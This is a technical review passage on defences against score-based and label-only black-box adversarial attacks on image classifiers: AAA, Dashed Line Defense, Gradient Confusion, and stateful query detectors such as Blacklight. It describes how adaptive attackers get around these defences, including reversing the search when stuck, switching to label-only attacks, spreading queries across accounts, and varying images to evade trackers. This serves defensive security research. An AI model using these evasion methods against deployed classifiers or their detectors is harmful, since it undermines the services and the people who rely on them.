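An attacker who knows about the reversal can look for higher losses instead. In a 100-query test by Chen, Huang and colleagues, this strategy lowered accuracy under the linear version from 81.4% to 57.3%. They therefore designed a sine version, in which the returned loss swings smoothly above and below the true one. It held accuracy at 76.4%.

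Fu and colleagues showed in February 2026 that this wasn't enough, because the sine version still has stretches where the returned loss rises with the true loss and others where it falls as the true loss rises. An attack can exploit both by reversing its search direction whenever it stops making progress. On the network RegNet-Y, this lowered accuracy under the sine version from 61.7% to 41.5%.

### Dashed Line Defense

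Fu and colleagues' answer is Dashed Line Defense (DLD), which makes the returned loss jump between two lines. Let $b = \lfloor L/\tau \rfloor \tau$ be the start of the interval that contains the true loss. The service returns one of

$$L_{\text{high}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)(L - b), \qquad L_{\text{low}} = b + h\tau - h(L - b).$$

The upper line falls when the true loss falls, while the lower line rises. The defence cuts each interval into narrow strips and alternates between the two lines. In the main tests, τ is 6, $h$ is 0.3 and each strip is 0.12 wide. Suppose an attacker lowers the true loss by 0.1 at a time:

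| True loss | Returned loss | Apparent reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 4.88 | – |
| 4.3 | 0.51 | 4.37 |
| 4.2 | 4.74 | −4.23 |
| 4.1 | 4.67 | 0.07 |
| 4.0 | 0.60 | 4.07 |

A greedy attack gets stuck after accepting an image with a true loss of 4.3, which is returned as 0.51. It rejects images with true losses of 4.2, 4.1 and 4.0 because their returned losses are higher. It would even reject an image with a true loss of 1.1, returned as 1.47, but would accept one with a true loss of 4.5, returned as 0.45.

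The returned loss for each complete perturbation is fixed, so these rewards are also stationary. But they are misleading, because the image with the lowest returned loss may be a poor choice. For an attack such as CorrAttack, which learns the rewards for changes to the current image, the defence also breaks the assumption that rewards vary slowly. Here the true reward is 0.1 every time, but the apparent reward swings between about 4 and −4.

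Fu and colleagues prove a bound for a version that picks the upper line at random with probability $p$. If the clean image has a loss of at least τ and no proposal changes the loss by as much as $c$, a greedy attack succeeds with probability at most

$$p^{\lfloor (\tau - c)/c \rfloor},$$

even with unlimited queries. With τ = 6, $c$ = 1 and $p$ = 0.5, this is about 3%. The bound becomes weak if the attack can take large steps, as Square Attack does.

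They advise against the random version because an attacker can repeat a query until both values appear and then follow the higher one. They say this takes five queries on average when $p$ is 0.5, but it takes three, because the first query gives one value and seeing the other takes two more on average.

The main experiment used Square Attack on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images for each of three networks, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. Fu and colleagues compared four rules for accepting candidates: the usual greedy rule, the reversing rule, a rule that accepts worse candidates with a fixed probability, and simulated annealing, which accepts worse candidates less often as the attack proceeds. The table gives WideResNet-50's accuracy under each rule.

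| Attack rule | No defence | Random noise, ν = 0.02 | AAA, sine | AAA, linear | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverse when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Fixed probability | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

DLD had the highest worst-case accuracy, at 60.9%. It also had the highest on RegNet-Y (66.3%) and on the transformer-based MaxViT-T (81.4%).

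The annealing result is weak evidence of how well DLD would withstand a well-informed attacker. Annealing is a poor attack, since it left 58.1% accuracy even with no defence. At its starting temperature of 25, it accepts a candidate whose loss is 5 higher with probability $e^{-5/25}$, or 82%, so the scores have little effect on which candidates it accepts. Fu and colleagues call the outcome an equilibrium between attacker and defender, but it covers only the four rules they tried. An attack designed to work out which line each answer came from might do much better.

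The experiment includes no results for Bandits. In initial tests, Fu and colleagues found Bandits and SignHunter too weak to give meaningful results in this setting.

DLD never changes the predicted label, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but the returned margin can differ from the true one by up to 6 logits. If only two classes matter, true margins of 4.4 and 4.3 both mean about 99% confidence, but the service would report 99% for one and 62% for the other. A hospital that sends every scan below 90% confidence to a doctor couldn't rely on such scores.

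### Gradient Confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* describes a defence that uses the classifier's own gradients to choose misleading scores. Let $f$ be the true difference between the two highest probabilities and $\tilde f$ the difference the attacker sees. The defence looks for a probability vector $\tilde y$ that solves

$$\min_{\tilde y}\; \nabla f(x)^\top \nabla \tilde f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|y - \tilde y\|_1 \le 0.5,$$

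where $y$ contains the true probabilities. A negative inner product would mean that following the visible gradient makes the attack worse. If the solution changes the top class, the defence adjusts the scores to restore it. For ImageNet, it optimises only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities to save time.

The defence can't solve this problem exactly, because $\nabla \tilde f$ depends on how the optimised scores would change from one image to the next. Instead, it assumes that the altered logits respond to each pixel in the same way as the original ones. The paper justifies this assumption on the grounds that the two sets of scores differ only slightly, but functions with similar values can have very different gradients, and the defence itself depends on this.

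The measured angles don't fully explain the results either. On CIFAR-10, the visible and true gradients differed by about 25 to 28 degrees on average. At 27 degrees, a small step along the visible gradient would still make 89% of the best possible progress. Under the paper's theory, only about 15% of accept-or-reject decisions would be wrong because of the angle when the steps are small and random. Jumps between the separately optimised answers may do more than the angles to stop the attacks.

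The tests used 1,000 images per dataset, a budget of 1,000 queries and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10 was 1. The table gives attack success rates, with the sine version of AAA for comparison.

| Classifier | Attack | No defence | AAA, sine | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Bandits, ℓ2 | 82.7% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Bandits, ℓ∞ | 98.0% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
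| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 99.4% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Bandits, ℓ∞ | 87.1% | 37.9% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Bandits, ℓ∞ | 76.5% | 22.3% | 21.9% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 97.9% | 26.7% | 33.8% |

Gradient Confusion and the other defences all greatly weaken Bandits. Random Logit Scaling did slightly better than Gradient Confusion against the ℓ∞ version of Bandits on CIFAR-10, at 25.1%. On ViT-B/16, AAA did better than Gradient Confusion against SignHunter and both versions of Square Attack.

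On CIFAR-10, successful ℓ∞ runs of Square Attack took a mean of 11 queries under Gradient Confusion, compared with 112 without a defence. Most successes must therefore have come from the opening stripes or the first few squares, before misleading scores could affect the search much. BruSLeAttack changes a limited number of pixels and uses the results of earlier changes to choose the next. Gradient Confusion reduced its success rate from 79.8% to 38.6%.

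The defence caused no measured loss of accuracy, but it distorted the scores more than any other defence in the comparison. The mean ℓ1 distance between true and returned probabilities was 0.58 on ImageNet, compared with 0.28 for AAA. A distance of 0.58 means that 29% of the total probability moved between classes. The mean also exceeds the limit of 0.5, perhaps because the defence rescales the probabilities after optimising them. Classification takes about 15% longer with the defence.

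The paper tested Gradient Confusion against two attacks by someone who knows the defence. Averaging ten answers succeeded on 24.0% of images against ViT-B/16, and reversing direction when progress stalls succeeded on 30.1%. The more successful of the two attacks reached 40.5% against AAA and 36.2% against Random Logit Scaling. But ordinary Square Attack had reached 33.8% against Gradient Confusion on this network, more than either adapted attack. Averaging can't help against a deterministic defence and only uses up the query budget. The test therefore doesn't show how well Gradient Confusion would withstand an attack designed specifically for it.

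### When the attacker ignores the scores

Random Logit Scaling, AAA, DLD and Gradient Confusion all preserve the predicted label, so they barely affect label-only attacks. Chen, Huang and colleagues considered this acceptable in 2022 because label-only attacks then needed thousands of queries. DPAttack has since reached a 97.5% success rate on ResNet-50 with only 1,000 queries. Adding DLD to that network wouldn't change the result, since every label would stay the same. In Fu and colleagues' test, the strongest score-based rule succeeded on only 39% of images against WideResNet-50 with DLD, using up to 2,500 queries. The networks and images differ, but an attacker facing misleading scores would probably do better with a label-only attack.

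### Tracking similar queries

A service can also look for attacks in its query history, and this works against label-only attacks too. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) introduced the idea in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. The general rule, as *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes it, is to flag an image $x$ if

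$$\max_{q \in Q}\; \text{sim}\left(H(x), H(q)\right) > s.$$

Here $Q$ is the set of stored queries, $H$ extracts features from an image, sim measures the similarity between features, and $s$ is a threshold. The service can then reject the query or ban the account. Most attacks send many small variations of one image, which makes them easy to spot.

According to *Blacklight* (2020), the original detector ran only on small datasets and cleared its history after each detection, so an attacker with several accounts could continue. Blacklight instead computes short codes, called hashes, from pieces of each image and compares them with hashes from all accounts. It has reduced the success rate of some attacks to 0%.

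Detectors with a strict similarity threshold also flag honest users who send similar images, such as consecutive frames from a security camera. Loosening the threshold lets attackers avoid detection by making their queries less alike. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) identifies both problems in detectors that compare images one pair at a time.

The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) finds groups of similar images, then adds a second check for patterns over time in the scores the classifier returned. An attacker chooses each image based on earlier scores, so the scores tend to follow a trend. Lee and colleagues expect the scores of ordinary video frames to be independent of one another, although this seems doubtful when, for example, a car slowly approaches the camera.

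In the reported tests, the detector flagged every attack sequence from the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, SimBA and Square Attack, with a false-positive rate of at most 6%. An earlier detector had a false-positive rate of 42%. Even 6% could be too high for a public service. If one sequence in 1,000 contained an attack and the false-positive rate stayed at 6%, the detector would flag about 60 honest sequences for every real attack, so automatic bans would fall mostly on innocent users.

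An attacker who knows about the tracking can spread queries over several accounts, but this doesn't help if the defence keeps one history for all accounts. The attacker can also add variation to the images, though this makes each answer less useful for the attack. Lee and colleagues report that their detector withstood an existing attack that adds such variation. They also found that Blacklight's fast comparison could miss images that were still very similar, so their detector keeps its random choices secret.

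Tracking also makes noise harder to average out. In the earlier example, one reliable comparison took 400 queries on two images, and trackers are designed to detect that kind of repetition. The rewards are also no longer stationary, because the service may score the first copy of an image and refuse the second. A bandit algorithm that keeps returning to its best arm would be especially easy to detect. Forgetting old rewards wouldn't help, since the service would still have a record of the queries.
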